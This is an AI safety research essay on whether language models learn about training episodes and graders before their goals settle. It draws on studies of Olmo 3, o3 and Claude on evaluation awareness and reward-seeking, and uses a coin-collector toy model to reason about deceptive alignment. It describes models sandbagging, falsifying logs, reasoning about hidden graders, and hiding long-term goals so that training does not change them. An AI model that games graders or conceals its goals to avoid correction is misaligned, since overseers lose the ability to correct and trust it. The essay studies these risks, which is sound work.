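In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger described a model that simultaneously learns more about the world and refines its proxies, the rough stand-ins for the intended goal that steer its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Hubinger argued that most early improvement on hard tasks comes from understanding the world, because a crude proxy is easy to find and refining it brings diminishing gains. Developers already use far more computing power for pre-training, which is mostly about modelling the world, than for fine-tuning.

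On this account, the most useful thing left for a model to learn is eventually that it is in training and how that training works. Hubinger thought a model would probably learn this before its proxies were accurate. An agent acting in the world should learn it quite early, because it can't plan well without knowing what it is. The timing was much less clear for plain pre-training. A model has to know a good deal about gradient descent to predict the text of machine-learning papers, but Hubinger thought the language models of 2022 did not understand that they were in training themselves.

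Carlsmith expected general knowledge to come easily and was less sure about self-locating knowledge, but he had no detailed view of the timing either. As possible evidence of self-locating knowledge, he discussed GPT-4's ability to state that it was GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI. GPT-4 might have memorized this as the right reply to a certain kind of question, but Carlsmith was wary of that explanation. He thought that if such a claim fits smoothly into everything else a model does, we should assume by default that the model understands it. His extreme example of a system that needs this kind of understanding is a robot butler, which has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants.

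One could also have argued that pre-training would produce no self-location. Almost no web text contains clues about the model that will later be trained on it, and knowing "I am a model in training" does not help to predict the next word of a recipe. This knowledge would then do little to lower the training loss, so gradient descent would be unlikely to build it before fine-tuning.

An early measurement roughly fitted these expectations. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) tested 16 models on more than 13,000 questions about themselves and their circumstances. Chat models did better than the base models they came from, but not on tests of general knowledge, so fine-tuning had apparently added something specific to the model's own situation. Some of the gain could still be memorized, since developers train chat models to say that they are language models. The test partly guards against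 this by including tasks in which models must predict their own behaviour and recognize text they have written.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

To find out when awareness appears, researchers need copies of a model from different points in its training, which companies rarely publish. The Allen Institute for AI did publish them for Olmo 3, its family of open models. After pre-training, the developers applied three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, produces the "Think" models.

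Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it, at all four stages. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested ordinary use or a test, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Averaging the differences in activations gave a direction $\hat{v}$. The score of a new prompt $x$ is how far its activations $a(x)$ lie along that direction:

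$$s(x) = a(x)^\top \hat{v}$$

The probe should score ordinary conversations higher than test questions. Heidari and colleagues tested this on 100 real ChatGPT conversations and 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer of every model, including the base models, a random conversation scored higher than a random test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at several layers of the Olmo models, the probe did worse than guessing.

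Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved the separation, which stayed about the same in later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the direction. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.998 between any two of the three stages after the base model. Between the base model and those stages, it was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

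The result for the base models is compatible with the argument that pre-training gives a model no reason to locate itself. The web contains exams, benchmarks and chat logs, and a model predicts them better if it can tell them apart. It could represent "this is a test question" as a fact about the text without representing that it is the one being tested.

Heidari and colleagues also used another model to look for signs of awareness in 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each checkpoint. The percentages of answers with any such sign were:

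| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Preference tuning | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Think | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Even the highest figure is only about one answer in 16, and most of those answers contained only weak or ambiguous signs. The base models also had less room to mention a test, because they answered directly, without the written reasoning of the Think models.

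In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured spoken awareness (awareness that a model puts into words) at more points in training. They sampled eight responses to each of 444 harmful or adversarial requests. At the end of pre-training, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning traces mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after preference tuning, and rose again during reinforcement learning.

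The training data largely explain the first rise. Olmo learned to imitate answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of the safety-related answers that Bharadwaj and Kirk checked mentioned a test. Olmo may have picked up such remarks as part of a style of reasoning, which is close to the memorization that Carlsmith discussed.

The fall is harder to explain. In the preference-tuning data, 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model mentioned tests less because 8% was still well below 21%. A commenter on their post objected that preference tuning responds to the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which should have raised the rate. Perhaps some other feature of the preferred answers lowered it. Heidari and colleagues found a fall at this stage only in the smaller model, so the result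 may also depend on the questions.

### The rise during reinforcement learning

The evidence is better for the second rise. Olmo 3.1 32B Think had the same training data as its predecessor but about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Bharadwaj and Kirk report that Aranguri and Bloom found the newer model mentioned tests almost twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk took their own measurements at ten points during this stage and found an overall increase of about 1.5 times across five benchmarks, and of 2 to 2.5 times on the one with the most realistic prompts. They couldn't examine the responses that had earned reward, because the developers had not released them.

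*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a larger rise in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model identified the task as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't just started to call everything an alignment test. Schoen and colleagues first noted the rise on alignment tests in 2025.

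A broader kind of reasoning, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, became more common on both kinds of test. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, such as hidden checks on its code. In one scenario, metagaming increased steadily while the responses stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader, the program or model that scores its work.

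Anthropic's models show a similar trend. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cites Anthropic's report that spoken awareness of being evaluated rose as Claude Opus 4.5 was trained.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes Anthropic's own search for grader awareness inside its models during training. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, an activation monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its training reward fell. This drop is the most direct support for Hubinger's expectation that knowledge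 of training would eventually improve performance, since the model was apparently using that representation to earn reward.

### Awareness that a model doesn't put into words

Most of these figures are based on what a model writes, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Judged by the second measure alone, the newer model would seem less aware. The first measure is also imperfect, because the question may prompt a model to notice something it had missed while working.

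Another way to study silent awareness is to train a model to leave some other trace of it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models that write type hints, which are optional labels in code, more often on tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the main model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often on tests, and a smaller model still showed a gap of 65 points. By default, though, silent awareness may be uncommon in such models. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* found that similar models verbalized nearly all of their awareness unless told to answer without reasoning.

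Probes don't yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, but ten probes, including one built much like Heidari and colleagues', did not consistently beat chance. Neither did two other kinds of tool. A probe can therefore separate test questions from ordinary conversations without showing which questions a model took for tests. In the Olmo models, too, the probe's score for a prompt had little relation to whether the model mentioned a test in its answer.

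The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes a tool that turns a model's activations into written explanations. The explanations mention an unspoken suspicion of being tested more often during tests than during real use, and less often once researchers make the tests more realistic. This is the expected pattern, but nobody can check the individual explanations against what the model believed.

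Dating when a model learns to recognize tests requires separating recognition from mention. In Olmo, the probe's performance hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, but the larger model continued to mention being tested more often. Reinforcement learning may have made that model more likely to mention something it already represented. The results for Claude Fable 5 suggest that the representation can also grow.

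### From recognizing a test to knowing about an episode

A model could recognize every test it took without knowing anything about episodes. Most tests take place outside training and never update the model's weights, so they contain no incentivized episode for the model to recognize. Some of the remarks that researchers count as signs of test recognition are even less relevant. Another reader of Bharadwaj and Kirk's post pointed to reasoning such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", in which the model suspects that a mischievous user, rather than a developer, is testing it.

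Models also mix up evaluation and training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote a response in which o3 mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while working out how its answer might be scored. By the end of this stage, they found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested or trained. It often mentioned Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in connection with tests unrelated to Redwood.

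Awareness of a grader is closer to knowledge of the episode. In an impossible coding task, o3 considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work. To reason like this, a model needs some idea of when its work stops and scoring begins. That point usually marks the end of the intuitive episode, although the incentivized episode may last longer.

One response from o3 goes further. In the scenario, o3 read that its answers to a survey would help decide what it could do in a later deployment, and was then asked to give a copy of those answers to a safety board. It reasoned about how to get the highest final reward and wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." This sounds like an episode-indexed goal, because it refers to the current conversation and excludes anything outside it, and o3 wrote it when the scenario offered something later. But this is a single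 transcript, which the researchers selected as an example. The model also seems to have suspected that the scenario was artificial, so it may have ignored the later deployment because it didn't believe it would happen. And a sentence in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of what the model would do if a later reward were real.

### Two ways for a goal to stop changing

The order also depends on when a model's goals crystallize, that is, when further training no longer changes them. People use "goal crystallization" in two senses that are easy to confuse.

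A goal can become fixed in two ways. It can settle early because training is path-dependent, meaning that the final model depends on what it happened to learn along the way. For example, a coin collector that first learns to go right might build all its later skills around going right. A goal can also stop changing because the model has worked out what training rewards and does it for the sake of that goal. The model then already behaves as training demands, so the updates have nothing to correct. This is a form of training-gaming, Carlsmith's term for performing well in training because one understands what it rewards.

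A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps to separate them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, a fraction $p$ of a model's responses show some trait. Let $r_1$ be the average reward of responses with the trait and $r_0$ the average reward of those without it. The change in $p$ is then proportional to the covariance between trait and reward:

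$$\Delta p \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Suppose the trait is the pursuit of a particular goal. Path dependence can fix the goal by bringing $p(1-p)$ to zero, because if every response pursues the same goal, there are none pursuing a different one for training to reward. Training-gaming fixes it by bringing $r_1 - r_0$ to zero, because the model earns the same reward whichever goal it has. Only training-gaming requires the model to know about training, so path dependence can fix a goal before the model has any situational awareness, while training-gaming can fix one only afterwards.

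Neither route is completely secure. The formula treats responses as separate, but updating a neural network can also change its behavior on inputs it was never trained on. And when $r_1 - r_0$ is zero, there is no pressure to change the goal or to preserve it, so it could drift.

The evidence is mixed on path dependence, the degree to which similar training runs end in different places. Hubinger cited language models that performed very differently on new tasks after identical fine-tuning, and reinforcement-learning runs that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail with the same setup. Grokking is evidence for low path dependence, because a network struggles with an arithmetic task for a long time and then converges on the exact method, apparently regardless of what it did before. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

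A small experiment shows how far training runs can diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order within each of two setups, and had it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and one gave itself high marks by declaring its draft complete and well structured. But these runs had no fixed target. A small early difference in which answers a model preferred changed its rewards, which then reinforced that preference, so training with an external grader is probably less path-dependent than this experiment suggests.

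Even with a fixed target, a model's starting point affects the result of reinforcement learning. If a trait brings 0.4 more reward, the right-hand side of the formula is about 0.004 when 1% of responses show the trait and 0.1 when half of them do, so the more common trait grows about 25 times as fast. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect of this kind. At $p = 0$ a trait can't grow, and *Trait Hitchhiking* confirms this in a toy model. The same toy model shows that a trait can spread without earning any reward, as long as it tends to occur in responses that earn reward. A goal could spread in this way too.

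### What reinforcement learning still changes

Højmark and colleagues found that at least one of a model's basic dispositions, reward-seeking, changed during reinforcement learning, which we would not expect if goals settled during pre-training. They define reward-seeking as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is difficult to measure because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that wants to please its grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend.

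To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The percentages that broke it were:

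| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Later | 87 | 9 | 78 |

A separate experiment used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints again followed the grader more, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another without mentioning the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

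These checkpoints came from the same kind of training in which o3's metagaming rose, so knowledge of graders and the tendency to follow them seem to have grown together. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect, even though Olmo referred to tests more often over the same stage of training. These results suggest that a model can talk more about tests without becoming more inclined to please its grader, although Olmo's training was quite different from that of a frontier model.

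A toy model in *Physics of RL* also gives a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to spread reward-seeking. It supports the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor for it to dominate. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures involved, which would let researchers compare and test such arguments.

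A model's reward-seeking can change even if its goals don't. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else. The second kind of model might have settled on its goal long before, and started to follow the grader only when it learned that doing so would help. The o3 results show that something in the model kept changing during reinforcement learning, but that could have been its goals, its beliefs about training, or both.

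Later safety training raises the same difficulty. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the version that OpenAI released. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In another, where a high score would block the model's deployment, deliberate underperformance and similar actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming more than doubled. The first result could mean that a model's aims are still easy to change after it has learned about graders, or that the model learned that graders punish falsified logs and stopped mentioning graders in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

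Højmark and colleagues cite one piece of evidence, which they call preliminary, that awareness makes goals harder to change. Schoen and colleagues had found that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. One would expect this if the updates changed the model's beliefs about what graders reward but not its goals.

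### The likely order in two kinds of system

A language model almost certainly acquires general knowledge about episodes before reinforcement learning gives it any goal. Its pre-training text describes reward, gradient descent and time limits. By the end of pre-training, Olmo 3 already distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation to some extent. Then, before any reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning sharpened that distinction and taught the model to talk about tests.

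The timing of self-locating knowledge is less clear. In o3 and Claude Fable 5, reasoning about graders increased during reinforcement learning, which is also when a model acquires many of its dispositions as an agent. The knowledge and the dispositions probably develop together, and either could come first in a particular run. A model also starts this stage with some dispositions, since it has already learned to imitate people and other models that pursue their own aims. If some of those aims survive, they came before the model had much reason to apply the idea of an episode to itself.

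All the evidence for this order is indirect. The Olmo studies measured recognition of tests, and the o3 studies measured reasoning about graders and willingness to follow them. None examined whether a checkpoint represented the span over which its actions earned credit, or whether it cared about anything after that span. Developers also increasingly include text from existing assistants in their training data, as Olmo's did, so the order could differ between generations of models.

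An agent trained from scratch probably acquires a goal first. The CoinRun agent learned to go right without being trained on any text about machine learning, and nothing in its game would have rewarded it for discovering that it was in training. It might eventually have learned to track the time left, as Hopper did, but that is only a small part of knowing what an episode is. Hubinger predicted that acting agents would become aware early, but he assumed environments so demanding that an agent could not do well without understanding its own situation. In a simple simulation, an agent can have something like a goal throughout training and may never learn that it is being trained.

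## What follows if the goal forms before the model knows about episodes?

Carlsmith considers what could happen if an agent that already wants coins finds out that its activity comes in episodes:

1. Developers reward a model for the coins it collects in each episode, and it comes to want coins before it knows that other episodes exist.
2. Because it knows of no other coins, it acts the same way whether its goal is "coins in this episode" or "coins over all time". Both goals earn the same reward, so the updates don't favour either.
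3. The model learns that there are other episodes with coins in them, and that it can affect how many it gets there.
4. It now cares about those coins too.
5. It also learns that training is changing it. It concludes that it will get the most coins in the long run by earning high reward for now and keeping its goal until training ends.

The argument depends most heavily on step 4. In Carlsmith's view, one of the weaker parts of the usual story is the assumption that a model will happen to acquire a long-term goal ambitious enough to motivate step 5. If the goal was only "coins", with no mention of time, it is an open question what the model will want next.

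Step 2 has parallels in real experiments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a simulated world that rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so another key was always useful. When the test world had more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the CoinRun agent's running to the right as a famous example of a correct output produced for the wrong reason.

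When their surroundings changed, these agents kept habits that training had never penalized. They didn't learn a new fact and then reconsider what they wanted. The habits weren't especially far-reaching either, since "go right" extends no further into the future than "get the coin". So the experiments support the claim that two goals can earn equal reward throughout training, but they don't show that an agent will end up with the broader one.

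### What the agent might want next

Suppose the coin collector learns that a new episode starts after each reset, and that its actions now can affect how many coins it finds in later episodes. It might come to care about the coins in every episode, or still care only about those in the current one. Or it might never have had a definite goal, only a loose set of drives that it later has to sort out.

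Ngo and colleagues give reasons to expect such a model's goal to extend beyond the episode. They argue that models capable of many unfamiliar tasks will have learned high-level concepts that still apply outside training, and will probably frame their goals in those concepts. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A more advanced model might similarly apply a goal of following instructions to tasks much longer than any in its training. Similarly, people grow up wanting the approval of those around them, and some go on to seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler for a network to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Even if each run is short, a model could pursue a long-term goal by starting new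 copies of itself that share the goal.

The French example only partly fits the coin case, because InstructGPT had already learned some French before developers trained it to follow instructions, whereas the coin collector forms its goal before it knows about other episodes. Still, the example suggests that a model won't necessarily adopt a restriction just because all its training fell within it. "In this episode" would be such a restriction for an agent that has never had to choose between episodes. But concern for present results may not extend to later ones as easily as instruction-following extended from English to French.

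The agent would still pursue only coins in the current episode if training had only taught it to respond to coins within reach. Ngo and colleagues count a model as having a goal if it represents outcomes it could influence, predicts which actions would lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. An agent that simply turns towards any coin it sees may do none of this. It never sees coins from other episodes, so learning about them would not change what it does.

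The difficulty of the original task probably matters. An agent that only had to pick up coins in plain sight could manage with something like a reflex. One that had to plan routes to hidden coins would need to represent coins it couldn't see, and could then more easily apply the same goal to coins in the next episode.

### Steps, minutes and months

The possible mismatch between model time and calendar time gives Carlsmith another reason to expect the goal to extend beyond the episode. To limit a goal about results to the episode, the model has to confine it to some stretch of calendar time, which seems less likely if the model has little sense of calendar time while its goals are forming. Carlsmith also worries that discussing episodes at such length makes them seem a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are.

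Research on current models fits the premise, since they estimate the remaining length of an answer more reliably than they track clock time. It is less clear that this makes goals longer. Suppose a collector learns to want coins within 600 steps, which take ten minutes in training. If developers later give it a job in which each step takes a day, its goal covers about 20 months. If they run it in a faster simulator, its goal covers less than ten minutes. The mismatch between steps and clock time can therefore shorten a horizon or lengthen it. Even in the slow job the goal still has an end, so the mismatch is no reason to expect the goal "coins over all time". But 20 months may be long enough to make scheming worthwhile, so developers should be careful about moving agents from fast simulations to slow real-world work.

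The argument is stronger for a model that has no sense of time while its goals form. Its goal has no time limit, so it doesn't exclude coins from later episodes. But a goal can stay within the episode without a time limit, as when a model cares only that its answer is honest. Uncertainty about time units is therefore a modest reason to expect longer horizons, mainly for goals about results.

### What reflection might settle

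Carlsmith also describes a model that reaches this point with no definite goal. Coin training might produce a jumble of habits, feelings and half-formed desires that favour getting coins, which could be enough for the model to do well for much of training. Later the model tries to make sense of them and decides that it "really wants" as many coins as possible over all time. According to Carlsmith, some analyses of AI risk, including ones by Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky, assume that a model will go through a step like this. In a loose human parallel, evolution gave people a tangle of impulses, and some have reflected on theirs and concluded that they should act for the sake of the very distant future.

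Carlsmith is sceptical that this tells us much about what AI systems will do. Some people have little interest in systematizing what they want, and seem able to do other demanding things well without doing so. Others reflect and still choose short-term goals, and a model whose drives mostly concern the present episode might do the same. People who work on AI safety may also be biased, because many of them care about the very long term and may assume that any rational mind would come to as well.

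Ngo and colleagues report a more confident argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expects agents' beliefs and goals to come closer to the rules of probability and expected utility as the agents become more intelligent, and he considers those rules inconsistent with goals of restricted scope. For example, an agent that is already fairly sure it has achieved its goal can still raise its expected utility by becoming surer, so it makes larger and larger plans. This is a reason to doubt that a goal will limit the agent's effort, but not a reason to doubt that the goal can have a time limit. As Lewis's centred worlds show, an agent can have consistent utilities for coins in its own episode. Such an agent might take extreme measures to make sure it gets its tenth coin, then lose all interest in coins from that episode once the ten minutes were over.

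Training could also favour one of the drives before the model has reflected on them. Carlsmith imagines a model with many drives, one of which, long-term curiosity, begins to motivate plans that include earning high reward. Gradient updates could then give this planning more and more of the network's resources, because each small increase would improve reward.

### One coin now or five later

An invented example shows how learning about later episodes affects an agent's reward. The agent normally earns 10 coins per episode. In a fraction $q$ of episodes, leaving a particular one of those coins in the ground makes 5 extra coins appear in a later episode. The training algorithm credits each action only with coins from the same episode.

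| What the agent knows | Goal: coins in this episode | Goal: coins over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about later episodes | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| Leaving the coin brings 5 later | Takes the coin | Leaves the coin |
| Leaving the coin brings 5 later, but may also lead training to change its goal | Takes the coin | May take the coin |

An agent that knows nothing about later episodes expects to lose any coin it leaves, so it takes the special coin under either goal and earns 10. Once it knows about the later payoff, an agent that wants coins over all time gives up an average of $q$ coins per episode. As a share of its reward, this costs

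$$\frac{q \times 1}{10}$$

which is 0.1% if the special coin appears in 1% of episodes and 2% if it appears in 20%.

The extra coins eventually arrive, and if they arrive during training, an agent that always leaves the special coin collects an average of $10 - q + 5q = 10 + 4q$ coins per episode, or 10.8 at $q = 20\%$. Its developers would see its scores rise. A plain policy gradient would still push the agent towards taking the coin, but developers who kept whichever version had the highest average score would unintentionally favour the long-term goal.

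Even an agent that cared only about its own episode might leave the coin. Its episode would contain more coins if the agents in all episodes left theirs, and it might think of itself as choosing for all of them. Carlsmith compares plain policy gradients to causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. By that standard, leaving the coin gains the agent nothing in its own episode, so training would push against this reasoning too.

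### When training would correct the loss

Carlsmith uses "slack" for how far a model can fall short of the maximum reward without training correcting it. Low-slack training resembles a financial firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, while high-slack training resembles one that lets employees drink martinis at lunch and work on projects that have little to do with profit. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning currently has more slack than pre-training, and that developers could reduce it by training longer and on more data.

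The 0.1% loss is concentrated in the few episodes where the special coin appears. Leaving the coin in one of those episodes loses a tenth of that episode's reward. If coin totals vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2, about 32 episodes with each choice are enough for a one-coin difference to reach two standard errors. The agent would encounter those 64 episodes in about 6,400 episodes at $q = 1\%$, or 320 at $q = 20\%$. If we ignore the later coins, detecting the difference by comparing the average scores of two whole agents would take about 320,000 episodes from each agent at $q = 1\%$, or 800 at $q = 20\%$. An algorithm that compares different choices in the same situation can therefore correct a loss that developers would hardly notice in the average.

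The agent also has to take the coin sometimes, or there is nothing to compare. If it leaves the coin a fraction $p$ of the time when it finds one, then by the Price equation the average change in $p$ per training episode is proportional to

$$-\,q\,p\,(1-p) \times 1$$

This is zero for an agent that always leaves the coin. If it occasionally takes the coin, through random sampling or indecision, $p$ can start to fall. The fall from 99% to 1% takes twenty times as many episodes at $q = 1\%$ as at $q = 20\%$.

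A long-term goal can also reduce reward when there is no special coin. Carlsmith points out that a model wastes effort planning for consequences that can't affect its updates, which is one reason to hope that training will remove such goals. Suppose the agent earns its 10 coins evenly over ten minutes but spends six seconds of each episode thinking about later ones. It loses a tenth of a coin, or 1% of its reward, which is ten times its average loss from leaving special coins at $q = 1\%$. But the agent could stop this planning and keep the goal, which would then not reduce its reward until it had an opportunity to act on it.

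If no such opportunity comes up, even very strict training can't correct the goal. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a model that wants all gold things, not just gold coins. If coins are the only gold things in its world, the model can earn full reward however strict the training is. Training penalizes the broader goal only if the model encounters something like a gold cupcake that is easier to get than a coin.

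Alternatively, the order of learning may make no difference. Carlsmith discusses work by Chris Mingard and collaborators, who found that training sometimes gives roughly the same results as drawing networks at random until one performs well enough. If this were generally true, it wouldn't matter whether the goal or the knowledge of episodes came first. Carlsmith guesses that the path of training does matter. On this view, a scheming model would probably do worse than other models in a direct comparison because it has to do extra reasoning. Scheming is therefore most likely to arise if training produces a suitable goal early and then fails to replace it.

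### Training against the goal while the model doesn't see why

Developers can create such choices deliberately, which would make $q$ large. Carlsmith suggests offering the model chances to give up coins now for more coins later, then updating against the choice to do so. A model that doesn't know about training has no reason to hide what it wants, so it gives up the coin and the updates push against whatever made it do so, even if it doesn't understand the purpose of the exercise. Developers could do the same with curiosity or the pursuit of power, which help in many tasks, by including episodes in which these drives reduce reward.

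But developers can't offer a model a trade that it doesn't understand. If the coin collector knows nothing about later episodes, it sees only a coin that it can take or lose. It takes the coin and earns full reward, so training doesn't change a goal of collecting coins over all time. This ignorance was also one reason such a goal might survive. The method works only while the model knows that it can affect later episodes but doesn't know that training will change its goal. Carlsmith treats the whole period before situational awareness as an opportunity for this kind of training, so he doesn't address this difficulty.

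In a simulation, developers might be able to teach the agent about later coins without teaching it about training. For example, they could ring a bell after ten minutes and stop counting coins, but let the world continue for another five minutes so the agent discovers that there are still coins after the bell. They could then offer it one coin before the bell or five after it, and train it to choose the one coin. The agent might learn to disregard coins after a bell, but still care about later coins when an episode ends without a bell. It would also learn that its activity comes in stretches that end, which is part of what it needs to know to recognize an episode.

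Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is that developers may not think of every long-term goal compatible with high reward. Ngo and colleagues mention that a model might learn a misaligned goal along with narrow exceptions for cases where pursuing it isn't rewarded. After many one-for-five offers, the coin collector might take the coin whenever it recognized that kind of offer, but still dig a mine that yields coins next week. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, how fast a pattern of reasoning spreads depends partly on how far learning in one environment carries over to others. The effect of training against long-term goals may also depend partly on this. If little carries over, developers will have to correct each kind of trade separately.

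Counterexamples can fail even when they are common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes an experiment that trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, but the model earned reward only for being correct. Even when as many as half the suggestions in training were wrong, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in tests, presumably because copying still worked better than its own arithmetic. The coin collector doesn't have this problem, since it can always take the coin. But on harder tasks, a long-term drive might help an agent enough to survive many counterexamples.

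### Why the window may close

Once the model knows that training can change its goal, it may stop revealing what it wants. An agent that wants coins over all time may take the special coin because leaving it would lead to an update against that goal. In that case, the offer doesn't produce any behavior for training to correct.

In an example from Ngo and colleagues, a model that plans only for the short term acts on an unintended goal during training, and the updates change the model until it behaves as intended. Training could thus remove the short-term version of an unwanted goal but leave the long-term version, which gives the model a motive to hide the goal.

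The strength of this motive depends on how much the model would lose if its goal changed. Suppose the coin collector expects 10,000 more episodes after training. If training changed its goal to coins in the present episode, it would still collect 10 coins each time, but it would stop leaving special coins and so miss the net gain of 4 coins from each. In total, it would lose $4q \times 10{,}000$ coins, which is 400 at $q = 1\%$ and 8,000 at $q = 20\%$. Leaving one special coin now gains it 4 coins, so it should take the coin only if leaving it has more than a 1% chance of changing its goal at $q = 1\%$, or more than a 0.05% chance at $q = 20\%$.

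A single choice is unlikely to have a 1% chance of changing the whole goal, so at $q = 1\%$ the agent might well leave the coin and reveal its goal. It would have a much stronger reason to hide the goal if it expected bigger opportunities after training. In Carlsmith's version, the agent hopes to escape the threat of modification and pursue coins with far fewer constraints. A successor that cared only about the present episode might never try to do this.

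Carlsmith notes that offering trades can still help even after the model understands its situation, if it hasn't started training-gaming. With enough slack, the model might openly pursue its goal for some time after it could have worked out that hiding the goal was safer.

For language models, there may be very little time to correct a long-term goal before the model understands training. Carlsmith thinks a capable model might already be close to situational awareness when pre-training ends, and developers may be unable to tell when it becomes situationally aware. If the model's drives settle into definite goals only after it understands training, there may be no definite long-term goal to correct before then.

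Developers also want a model to consider some consequences beyond the episode. For example, they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for decades. Carlsmith suggests that developers may therefore already be using safety training to try to instill some goals that extend beyond the episode. Training against all such goals would conflict with part of what developers want.

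Some researchers are trying to shape models before most of their reinforcement learning. Geodesic, for example, studies the alignment-related properties that a model has after pre-training and initial fine-tuning. Since common dispositions can grow faster than rare ones, a change at this point could have a large effect later. But developers would then be shaping the goals of a language model that has little experience as an agent but has already learned what an episode is.

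## What follows if the model understands episodes before its goals form?

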